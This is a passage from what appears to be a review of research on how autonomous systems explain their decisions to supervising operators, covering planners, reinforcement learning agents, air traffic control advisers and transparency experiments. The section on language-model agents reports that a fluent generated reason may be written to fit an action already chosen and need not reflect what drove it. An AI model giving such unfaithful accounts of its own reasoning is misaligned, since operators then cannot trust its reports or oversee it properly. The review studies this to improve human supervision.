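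In the Fetch example, the person doesn't know that driving requires a tucked arm, that driving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The first fact is enough on its own, because once the person knows it, the optimal plan has four steps.

However, such a short explanation can fail when the person learns more. Suppose they later read in the manual that the torso must be down, but still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan now seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if none of the remaining differences between the models can invalidate it. Here, a monotonic explanation would include a second correction, that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Operators who will work with the robot for months are probably better off with the longer version.

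*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up study with human participants, found that people understood these explanations and thought them necessary. When asked to explain a plan themselves, some participants also compared its cost with that of alternatives, so people may want both kinds of explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that several sets of corrections can tie for smallest and that users value them differently, so size alone doesn't determine which set to show.

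The main difficulty is getting the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has this model, written in the same formal language as the planner's, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the machine can. Real software would have to approximate the model, and if the approximation is wrong, the explanation may repeat what the operator already knows and leave out what she doesn't. The re-planning method of Krarup and colleagues avoids this problem because the operator's question shows what puzzles her.

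Model reconciliation also doesn't show the operator whether the planner's model is right, since every correction moves her model towards the planner's. The operator who has read an intelligence report, for example, knows that one of the planner's constraints no longer matters, but the software would display a correction saying that it applies. This may still help her by identifying the exact fact in dispute, but she would have to recognise that the error was in the planner's model.

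### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Designers assign numerical rewards to outcomes, and the system learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring in the long run. This estimate is called the action's Q-value, and the system takes the action with the highest one. Comparing two actions' Q-values shows how strongly the system favours one over the other, but doesn't explain why it does.

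Reward decomposition keeps the different kinds of reward apart. Designers choose categories such as time and fuel, and the software learns a separate estimate for each category *c*. To choose an action *a* in a situation *s*, it adds them up:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*꜀(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a ship's autopilot has to choose between changing course and holding course. It counts only the drawbacks of each option, so all the scores are negative.

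| | Time | Collision risk | Fuel | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Change course | −4 | −1 | −2 | −7 |
| Hold course | −1 | −9 | −1 | −11 |
| Advantage of changing course | −3 | +8 | −1 | +4 |

Changing course scores 4 points higher overall because it gains 8 points on collision risk and loses 4 on time and fuel combined. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues introduced "minimum sufficient explanations" in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to keep such comparisons short. Here, collision risk would be enough by itself, because the gain on it outweighs both losses.

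The table also shows the operator what to check. If she has just heard by radio that the other ship is turning away, she can see that the decision depends on the −9 for holding course. The system would have held course if that score had been better than −5.

The software adds up these numbers to make its choice, so the interface can read them off. Designers must build the categories in before training, but this may not hurt performance. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that an agent in a highway simulation learned about equally well with and without the categories.

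Showing operators the rewards the designers set could mislead them, although it would be simpler. Septon and colleagues trained agents to play Pacman, where eating an ordinary pill earned 1 point and eating a ghost earned at least 20. An agent trained on those rewards still concentrated on the pills because the maze had so many of them. The separate Q-values reflect such opportunities to earn points, which a list of rewards leaves out.

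*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple war game and predicted at 14 points which target it would attack. After each prediction, some of them saw bars showing the estimated reward in each category. At the end, all of them described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Those who had seen the bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't.

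The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's estimates, which predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these estimates while still trying out moves, some of them bad. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. This is encouraging, because the flaw was hard to spot from the agent's behaviour. But about half of the participants had seen the bars, and most of them missed it.

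Reward bars show only the categories they were given. If the designers of the ship's autopilot left out noise near a harbour, no bar will show the operator that the autopilot ignores it. A single score also doesn't show when something will happen. The −9 could mean a likely collision in two minutes or a less likely but worse one in twenty. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this problem, which affects value estimates in general, by explaining an action through its expected outcomes over time. The bar also doesn't show which ship or radar reading produced the −9.

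### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to show which parts of the input affected the result. Anderson and colleagues made theirs by changing one thing at a time, such as removing a tank from the game map or altering a fort's health by 30 per cent, and running the network again after each change. The more the output changed, the brighter they coloured that object. They could do this separately for each reward bar. For the ship, a map for the collision score might highlight one vessel out of five.

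In their study, people who saw saliency maps described the agent somewhat better than people who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw both maps and bars did significantly better than people who saw no explanation. The maps did seem to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to lose. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

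Other results are less favourable to saliency maps. Septon and colleagues chose reward bars partly because users in an earlier study had found the maps hard to interpret correctly. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) argued that it was unclear whether the maps usefully explained the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that researchers had still mainly used them to explore. The maps may be more useful to a developer looking for ideas to test than to an operator who has to decide now.

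*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of how saliency maps mislead. An agent in a video game earned points by filling a hole in the ground, and one saliency map highlighted the scoreboard. The score changed because the agent filled the hole, so the map highlighted the effect instead of the cause. This mistake is easy to spot in a game, but an operator looking at a radar display crowded with unfamiliar symbols might not know that the map had highlighted the wrong place.

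Even a correct map shows only where the important information was. It would look the same whether a highlighted vessel was the reason to turn or the reason to hold course.

### Summaries of selected behaviour

Reward bars and saliency maps explain one decision. To learn what a system generally does, an operator could watch it work for hours, but most of that time would be uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for summarising an agent's behaviour, picks out the moments where the choice mattered most. In its original form, it measures the importance of a situation *s* by the gap between the best and worst actions:

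*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If the ship has only the two options in the table, the situation scores −7 − (−11) = 4. On the open sea, where changing course makes little difference, the score would be close to zero and the moment would not be included in the summary.

Septon and colleagues tested these summaries with and without reward bars. They trained agents with different priorities, such as a driver that favoured the right-hand lane and another that favoured speed. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS moments or the situations the agent met most often, and had to identify each agent's priorities. The bars helped more than the summaries, though HIGHLIGHTS also helped in Pacman. Combining both methods was especially useful when an agent's priorities were close together.

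The task is relevant to an operator who is getting to know a system or a manager deciding whether to adopt it. It is less relevant to supervision, because participants judged what the agents preferred and did not have to catch the agents' mistakes.

HIGHLIGHTS also depends on the agent's own estimates of what matters. An agent that has never learned that a narrow channel is dangerous will give all its options there similar scores, so the method will treat the channel as unimportant and leave it out of the summary. The summary would show an operator how the agent handles the dangers it has learned about, but to test it on other dangers, someone has to choose situations without relying on the agent's estimates.

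### Text generated with the action

A language model can produce reasons without a goal tree, a planning model or reward categories. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. An AI agent is an autonomous system built on a language model that acts by calling software tools. It generates both its reasons and its commands this way. For example, an agent working as a personal assistant might write that the dentist appointment is harder to move than the team meeting, then issue a command to move the meeting.

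A reason can influence what the agent does if the model generates it before the command, because it then becomes part of the input from which the model generates the command. If the command comes first, the model generates a reason to fit an action it has already chosen, though the operator may see the same sentence in both cases.

A learned driving model can use one network to produce both a path for the car and a short text, such as "slowing for a cyclist", from camera images. Developers can train it on recorded drives paired with written descriptions of what the driver did and why. The text may affect the driving if the network generates it first and uses it to choose the path. But if the network produces the text and the path separately from the same images, the text may have no effect on the path, even when both are sensible.

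Generated text has an advantage over the other methods because it can mention things the developers did not anticipate. A reward bar for collision risk can't show that a cyclist is looking over her shoulder. But the text does not identify which considerations determined the decision. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a fluent reason may make people more likely to accept a recommendation even if it does not faithfully show what the recommendation was based on.

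The same problem affects contrastive questions. If the user asks the assistant why it didn't choose Thursday, the model can generate a plausible answer without trying to fit the meeting into Thursday. Krarup's planner has to build the alternative before anyone can compare it with the original. Developers could require an AI agent to do the same by making it run a scheduling program with the meeting fixed on Thursday, which would give the user two actual schedules to compare.

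Mirsky and colleagues favour this kind of combination and suggest pairing language models with explicit records of beliefs, goals and commitments, much like those in BDI agents. The language model would propose what the user wants, and the record would store each proposal with its evidence and uncertainty. Users could then find the assumption behind an action, correct it, and see how the correction changes the result. They also suggest using model reconciliation to address differences between the user's and the agent's understanding of the task.

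Recording the user's goals would make the system's reasons much easier to inspect, but the record is only as accurate as the language model's interpretation of the conversation. If a user asks the assistant to keep Friday light and the model records a goal of keeping Friday free, the interface can correctly trace each cancelled meeting to that goal. The user will spot the mistake only if the screen also shows the words the model derived the goal from.

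## How should the reasons be presented on the screen?

A reason is hard to judge on its own. Operators who supervise aircraft or ships need something to compare a decision with, just as the assistant's user needed her own words to check the goal it had recorded. In physical work, they can compare the decision with the limits that any workable decision has to respect, which designers can often draw on the screen.

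### Drawing the limits of the work

Ecological interface design starts from those limits. It began in process control, and *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes how designers later applied it to the work of drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers. In *Designing for Situation Awareness*, Mulder, Borst and van Paassen point out that many researchers ask what operators are aware of, but few ask what operators should be aware of. To answer the second question, designers have to study the physics, rules and equipment of the job before they decide what to put on the screen.

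Cha and colleagues describe a drone display that shades the area each drone has covered or will cover, and leaves unshaded the part that the drone's battery is too low to reach. An operator can see that a plan will fail, even without knowing how the planner produced it.

The main limit in air traffic control is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, which is called a conflict, controllers instruct one or both to change heading, speed or height. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed a display for this task called the solution space diagram. Westin, Borst and Hilburn used it in their experiments for *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

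The diagram is a ring around the selected aircraft. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance represents speed. Each nearby aircraft rules out some combinations of the two, which the software colours as a roughly triangular no-go zone. If the arrow for the selected aircraft's present heading and speed ends inside a zone, there is a conflict. The software can draw its advice as another arrow in the same diagram, so the controller can see whether the suggested turn avoids all the other traffic and what other options are open.

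This kind of display works equally well for rule-based systems and neural networks, because it shows the situation rather than the system's inner workings. But several headings may be free of conflict, and Westin and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram doesn't necessarily explain why the system suggested one over another.

The diagram also depends on good data. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, adapted it to help people diagnose faulty advice, because automation is only as reliable as the data it receives. If an aircraft reports the wrong position, both the advice and the no-go zones may be wrong. Operators would need an independent source, such as a separate radar track, to notice the error.

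### Advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers may see that a suggested turn is safe and still reject it because they would have solved the conflict differently. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) call the fit between the machine's strategy and the person's "strategic conformance". In their experiment, 16 professional controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster when it matched their own strategy. The matching advice consisted of disguised replays of the controllers' own earlier solutions, but they still rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8 per cent, according to TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*.

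Westin and colleagues tried to find out why in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. One possibility was that controllers don't solve the same conflict the same way each time. All 14 met one conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic, and ten were consistent all four times by at least one of the researchers' four definitions. How consistent a controller appeared depended heavily on the definition. Turning aircraft A to pass behind B has much the same result as turning B to pass in front of A, so a controller who alternates between the two is consistent in the result but not in which aircraft she turns. A system built to imitate her might therefore copy the wrong feature of her style.

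Another possibility was prejudice against machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the experiment could not show whether the supposed source affected acceptance. They rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Two controllers also reported accepting advice they disagreed with.

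A larger study makes the benefit of matching look less certain. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden advice from three models. One model imitated the individual controller, another imitated the group, and the third optimised the solution regardless of their habits. In one Swedish scenario, the controllers agreed more with personal advice than with optimised advice, but in one Italian scenario they preferred the optimised advice.

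The personal models were weak because each had only six examples of a controller's solution to a given conflict. In Italy, the optimised advice came early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and aimed for about 10.5. The Swedish controllers may therefore have objected to late, overcautious advice rather than to advice in someone else's style.

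The same experiment tested how much information to show. The simplest display showed only the advised heading, a second added the solution space diagram, and a third also gave a written explanation that included the intended separation distance. The researchers expected more information to increase acceptance of the advice. They found no overall effect, and acceptance tended to be lower with more information.

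The written distance probably helped controllers notice when the advice didn't suit them. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual margin was close to the advised one typically left the distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim for understanding, which may make operators more or less likely to accept advice. However, these controllers were applying their own preferences rather than catching errors.

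Westin and colleagues suggest matching advice closely to controllers' own style when a system is new, then gradually moving towards better solutions as controllers come to trust it. This could keep controllers from rejecting a good system in its first months. But they acknowledge that a system that imitates people will sometimes reproduce their errors, and operators are probably least likely to question a mistake they would have made themselves.

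### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that propose instructions for aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to watch two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector and to say aloud whether the displays helped them understand what the agents were doing.

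After talking with controllers, the researchers chose to display relevant aircraft and plans. An aircraft is relevant if it limits what the selected aircraft can do safely and efficiently. Both agents' screens also showed a running list of the instructions the agents had issued.

Hawk follows rules, and treats an aircraft as relevant if it risks losing separation from the selected one. Hawk decides only the next instruction, so there is no plan beyond that to display, but controllers could judge from its past instructions whether it behaved as if it had one.

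Falcon optimises the plans of many aircraft together. It first looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the aircraft relevant to it. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those and optimises the plans for the whole group. The screen shows the relevant aircraft circled in colour and the plans as lines.

Highlighting the relevant aircraft helped the controllers diagnose errors. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft behind might catch up with it. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles.

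In another case, the display showed the controllers a questionable decision but not the reason for it. Hawk kept assigning headings to aircraft AKK8 when the controllers thought the aircraft could have gone back to navigating for itself. They could not understand why and called it "over controlling".

The controllers appreciated that Falcon showed a complete plan for each aircraft, but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One said that Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, and that this was "a lot to interpret". Showing everything the optimiser had considered gave the controllers more to check and made checking harder.

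The controllers did not always trust an agent they understood. They judged both agents by the standards of good controlling and often found them lacking. Even when control was safe and easy to follow, they might not trust it if a competent professional wouldn't do the job that way. Trust also fell with experience. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

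This is a problem for designs that show only physical limits. Hawk's headings for AKK8 may well have been free of conflict, in which case a solution space diagram would have shown nothing wrong with them. The controllers objected that the instructions were unnecessary. A display that takes their standards into account would also have to show information such as how often the agent intervenes, which is harder to draw than a no-go zone.

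Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, and the evidence is qualitative. They quote comments from the sessions but don't say how many controllers took part or how many errors the controllers caught or missed. The controllers were watching the agents rather than deciding whether to stop them.

### Text, graphics or conversation

Pictures suit information that operators have to locate or compare. Cha and colleagues cite a 2012 test of a display that showed pilots whether they would reach a point on time. A box around the aircraft turned blue if it was early and magenta if it was late, and pilots performed slightly better with this than with text. Words are better for causes and assumptions, which are hard to draw. The second IMPACT screen used both. It placed the written cause of an uncertain prediction at the same height as the hollow circle marking that prediction,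 so people could easily connect the two.

A language model can also present the reasons in conversation. In a study of drone intrusion alerts, Nguyen and colleagues compared this approach with a dashboard and with no explanations. All 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning.

The dashboard and the chat window used the same explanations. People could see how much each measurement had contributed to a verdict, how it generally affected verdicts, and what changes would have led to a different one. They could also change the values and see what happened. On the dashboard, they opened panels and read charts. In the chat, they typed questions, and a Llama language model ran the relevant analysis and summarised the result in prose.

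| Average | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the software | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to the right answer when the software was right (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept the right answer when the software was wrong (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The chat group rated its explanations slightly higher than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90) and reported slightly better understanding (3.78 against 3.68), but its decisions were no better. Accepting every verdict from the software would have produced an accuracy of 0.70 (14 of 20). On average, the chat group did about as well as that, and the dashboard group did only a little better. Both groups beat the people without explanations mainly because they followed the software, which was usually right.

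Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent story makes doubts less noticeable, while a dashboard encourages people to inspect the data. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. All five measures, including how often people switched answers, differed significantly across the three groups. However, the test statistic for RSR (38.26) looks surprisingly large for 57 people whose scores varied so much, so the result needs replication. The participants knew about AI but weren't necessarily drone operators, who might be quicker to spot an implausible story.

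For now, a sensible compromise would be to let operators ask questions in ordinary language and have the system answer with the chart or measurement itself, keeping any prose short.

### All at once or on request

Hiding detail until someone asks for it keeps the screen clear. Cha and colleagues recommend this for the squad robot, so that operators can ask to see how it weighed its motives.

Westin and colleagues tested two versions of the solution space diagram with nine trainees. Both versions gave access to the same information. One showed the full triangular zones for every speed. The other showed only the headings open at the current speed, and trainees had to scroll through the other speeds in steps of 10 knots.

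Trainees found the full version more cluttered, but it helped them understand the reasoning behind a suggestion, and they preferred to work with it. They also consulted it slightly less often, though not significantly so. The choice of display had no detectable effect on how often trainees accepted suggestions (26 of 36 overall), but nine people is too few to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had told trainees that every suggestion would solve the conflict, so the experiment can't show which version would better help someone catch bad advice.

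Falcon's cluttered screen suggests that an interface can show too much at once. But showing details only on request also has a weakness, because operators have to suspect a problem before they ask. Designers should probably keep anything that ought to raise suspicion always visible, such as a breached limit or an old weather report, and put the supporting calculations behind a click. A controller could then see the plan for one aircraft and open the plans for the others when something looked odd.

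### Before or after the action

An operator can stop a bad decision only if the reasons appear before the system acts. But a ready-made answer may replace the operator's own thinking. In an experiment described in *Fault management in supervisory control*, thirty maritime students diagnosed disturbances using one of two tools. Both tools gave the same correct advice, but one gave it directly and the other first required the students to enter the symptom values. The students who received the advice directly took more incorrect actions.

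Entering the values may have made the students look at the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar step for drone alerts when the software reports low confidence in its verdict. Operators would have to connect the verdict to a specific trend in the charts before confirming a countermeasure. This would take time, so it suits an alert that can wait a few minutes much better than a missile warning that leaves the crew one minute to decide.

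Explanations shown after the action still help operators spot patterns. Bluebird's controllers could use the list of past instructions to judge whether Hawk was behaving consistently, and repeated failures made one of them lose confidence. A single explanation before each action would make such patterns hard to see. Operators who review decisions afterwards also have more time, as did the people checking drone alerts, who were auditing incidents that had already happened.

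### Ways of drawing uncertainty

When uncertainty is shown as a percentage, people read it badly near the ends of the scale. Cha and colleagues give the example of a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, which changes the odds only from 1:1 to 1.22:1, while a rise from 95 to 99 per cent changes them from 19:1 to 99:1. The second rise cuts the chance of error from one in 20 to one in 100, yet people tend to give it too little weight. Even in the middle of the scale, numbers have not led to better decisions than phrases such as "somewhat likely".

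The screen can also show uncertainty by blurring a symbol. In a 2002 experiment by Finger and Bisantz, which Cha and colleagues review, people had to decide whether a symbol was friendly (a dove) or hostile (a skull and crossbones). The less certain the classification, the more the software degraded the image. People who saw only the degraded images did better than those who also saw probabilities. A blurred missile symbol on the Patriot screen would have warned the crew that the classification was uncertain, as long as the software had estimated its uncertainty correctly.

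Other displays show different kinds of uncertainty separately. One prototype for identifying air threats used red circles to show uncertainty in an aircraft's position and a yellow line of varying thickness to show uncertainty in the sensor readings. People who saw these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification than people who didn't. In a related test, operators trusted a system more when it showed how likely its suggested identification was to be correct, which is an improvement only if the system was reliable enough to justify that trust.

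A faded or blurred symbol shows that something is uncertain but not why. In the IMPACT experiments, marking an outcome as uncertain was especially useful when the screen could also show the cause, such as the unknown condition of the road near the east gate. An operator who knows this can send someone to check the road.

Displays of limits can also hide uncertainty. The edge of a no-go zone looks exact, but wind and small errors affect where aircraft fly, so a controller who chooses a heading just outside the zone might be left with no margin. Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014), in *Ecological interface design*, raised a similar concern about a tool for planning flight paths and developed a measure of how well a path would withstand random disturbances. For pairs of crossing aircraft, this measure captured information that the tool did not show. The researchers suggest displaying it so that controllers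 can choose safer margins, but their study was a computer analysis and did not test whether controllers would do so.

### Handover, emergencies and workload

The information an operator needs on the screen changes abruptly when she has to take over. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, which operators supervise from a centre on shore. It found that unsafe operator actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

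While the ship is sailing itself, the operator mainly has to decide whether to take control. She can take over unnecessarily or at the wrong time, or fail to take over when she should. After taking over, she has to diagnose the problem, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. One hazard analysis in the review identified about 51 per cent more ways for decisions to go wrong under remote control than under supervision. The analysis covered possible errors, so it doesn't measure how often operators make them.

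The problem gets harder when one person watches several ships. One researcher has proposed that an operator supervise six vessels in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. If an alarm sounds on a ship the operator last checked 50 minutes ago, she has to work out where the ship is, what is near it and what the autopilot is trying to do. The researcher also proposed a standard display for such moments, with coloured alerts, a brief account of how the ship has departed from its plan, and a short list of possible responses.

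Zhang and colleagues propose software that adapts explanations to the operator's workload. It would combine information about outside dangers, such as traffic and poor visibility, with signs of how the operator is coping, such as slow responses or recent interventions. It would then choose whether to show a brief overview, fuller reasons, the system's uncertainty, alternative actions or an emergency explanation for taking over. Adapting explanations addresses a real problem, because extra layers of information have not consistently improved situation awareness in the studies they reviewed.

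The scheme is only a proposal, and its main difficulty is estimating workload. A slow response may mean the operator is overloaded, bored or thinking carefully, and each case needs a different display. Removing the reasons from someone who is thinking carefully would be a serious mistake. A screen that rearranges itself also conflicts with consistency, one of the standard rules of display design that Cha and colleagues list. Operators find information faster when it is always in the same place.

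A more cautious version would keep the layout fixed, highlight the most urgent items and let the operator open or close the rest. Simulator trials of handovers could compare this with the adaptive version by measuring how quickly operators take control and whether they choose a safe manoeuvre. Many of the ship displays in the review are still prototypes or simulations, with little evidence from ships in regular operation.

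## Do operators who see the reasons supervise autonomous systems better?

In most experiments on this question, software recommends a plan and a person either accepts it or picks the alternative, which is a simpler task than taking over a ship. The researchers know which plan is better, so they can count how often people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. On the whole, people who see the system's reasons decide better, but the reasons have helped them more dependably to accept right recommendations than to reject wrong ones. Some added information has made people perform worse.

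### The IMPACT experiments

The clearest success comes from the planner for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had each participant complete eight missions with each of three versions of the screen. The plainest version showed the two plans. The next added the reasons the planner ranked plan A higher, and the fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Plan A was the wrong choice in three of the eight missions on each screen.

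| Screen | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara. For the plainest screen, Bhaskara reports only that the rates differed from those for the second screen by 11 and 12 points. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by the five right and three wrong recommendations. People who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

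Seeing the system's reasons made people more likely to accept right plans and to reject wrong ones. Adding the list of uncertainties raised correct rejections by another 14 points, but the two-point change in correct acceptances was not significant.

The extra information did not measurably slow participants' decisions or increase the workload they reported. Participants also found both of the fuller screens more usable than the plainest one.

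The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Participants' trust in how the system analysed information did not differ between screens, but they rated their trust in how it chose actions higher with the fullest screen than with the plainest, although the planner was wrong equally often with both. They may have been rating how well they could work with the planner rather than how good its recommendations were.

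Mercado and colleagues expected no change in the first rating, because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate. The planner went wrong only by leaving something out, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond when a displayed reason is false.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with a base-defence task. Participants again made better decisions with the more transparent screens, and their trust better matched the planner's reliability. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but this time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

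Accounts of this experiment differ on what the three screens contained. The 2020 article lists basic information, then reasons, then uncertainties. Bhaskara, who worked from a 2016 paper, lists plans with reasons, then projected success, then uncertainties. By her account, people accepted correct recommendations most often on the screen with all of this information and least often on the screen without projections, but the 2016 paper did not report whether the differences were significant. People rated the screen with projections but no uncertainties highest for usability, and the screen that added uncertainties lowest.

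Other summaries of this research also report that uncertainty is unpopular. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which covers two studies, found that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could lower usability and trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also based on two studies, found that trust stopped rising once uncertainty appeared on the screen. Neither result is a good reason for designers to remove it, because in Mercado's experiment, adding uncertainty helped people with wrong recommendations more than any other addition did.

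### The convoy experiments

Adding one line of text can reduce operators' over-reliance on an autonomous system, but adding a second can undo the benefit. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017) with RoboLeader, the program that recommends changes to a convoy's route. Participants supervised three vehicles in a simulated city while handling messages from headquarters and watching for threats. RoboLeader suggested six route changes in each run, two of which were wrong.

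One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. In the first experiment, the only other information participants had was about their current route.

People who saw only the short reason accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either other group. Those who also saw the report's age did not do significantly better than those who saw no reason. The three groups rejected correct suggestions about equally often, so the short reason made people less complacent without making them more suspicious in general. Response times and overall workload also did not differ.

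Bhaskara reports that the group that made the fewest wrong acceptances rated the interface less usable than the other two groups did. It also trusted the system least. Its trust ratings were significantly lower than those of the group with the longer message, although the overall comparison of the three groups was not significant. A developer choosing a display from these ratings would have picked the longer message.

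Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, conclude that short explanations reduced misuse and that "superfluous information" hurt performance. The age of the fog report was superfluous here because participants could not check the fog.

In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Across the RoboLeader studies, these differences included gaming experience, spatial ability and how well people thought they could control their attention. Barnes and colleagues infer that training and decision aids should suit the individual.

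A simpler explanation for the weaker effect may be that people could compare the two routes for themselves, so RoboLeader's reason added less to what they already knew. The extra route information also seems to have reduced the harm done by the longer message, as Wright and colleagues suggest. If so, whether an explanation helps depends partly on what else is on the screen.

Predictions have also had mixed effects. In two earlier experiments by Wright's group, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and tried to save resources. One of the fuller displays added reasons, and the other added both reasons and predicted consumption. In the first experiment, the display made no difference. The second experiment added a robot that used fuel and battery power. People with the plainest display used the most fuel, but those who saw predictions used significantly more than those who saw reasons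 without predictions. Battery use did not differ, and people spent longer at each checkpoint with either of the fuller displays.

### The squad robot

In experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, participants watched a simulated robot travel with its squad and answered questions about it. They did not have to accept or reject a plan, so the experiments tested whether they understood the robot.

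Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the features of the environment that helped or hindered it, and the third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The researchers expected each addition to improve situation awareness, but they found no significant difference between the groups in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose over the session only in the second group, which saw reasons but not predictions.

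Boyce and colleagues nevertheless concluded that transparent displays had the potential to improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. Their results give some support to the claim about trust. They found no improvement in situation awareness, but with about fifteen people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

In a later experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues tested four versions of the icon display, with predictions and uncertainty added in separate steps. They paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about its status, its reasoning and the outcome it predicted. All groups answered the status questions equally well. People who saw predictions without uncertainty scored higher on the robot's reasoning than people who saw only the reasons, and higher on predicted outcomes than both groups with plainer displays. People who also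 saw uncertainty did not score significantly better than any other group.

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports that transparency had a significant overall effect on situation awareness and trust, with no difference in workload or usability. Part of this effect may be built into the test, because two of the four groups could see the robot's predicted outcome on the screen and the others had to work it out. Better answers about the prediction may show only that people could read the icon. The improvement in answers about the robot's reasoning is more interesting, because both groups in that comparison could see its motive.

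A better understanding of the robot doesn't necessarily lead to better supervision of it. Participants couldn't stop the robot or change its route, so it is unknown whether those who scored higher would have intervened at better moments.

In a larger study, Daronnat and colleagues (2022) tested six visual explanations on 180 people online. Explanations that helped people perceive the situation led to better performance, while those meant to help them understand it raised trust. Descriptions of the situation also worked better than instructions about what to do.

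### When the explanation contains the mistake

In IMPACT, people could catch a wrong plan because they had read something the planner hadn't considered. Operators may also have to catch miscalculations by a system that has all the facts. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) built an experiment around such errors in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

In one experiment, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Each mission had a weight for each score, and conditions on the map, such as rain, could raise or lower a score. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right three times in four. Participants knew it could be wrong, had 25 seconds to decide and found out after each mission whether they had been right.

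For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. For the other half, it also marked the better vehicle on each factor and drew bar charts of the calculation. Each bar had a symbol above it for any condition the Recommender had included, along with the amount it had added or subtracted.

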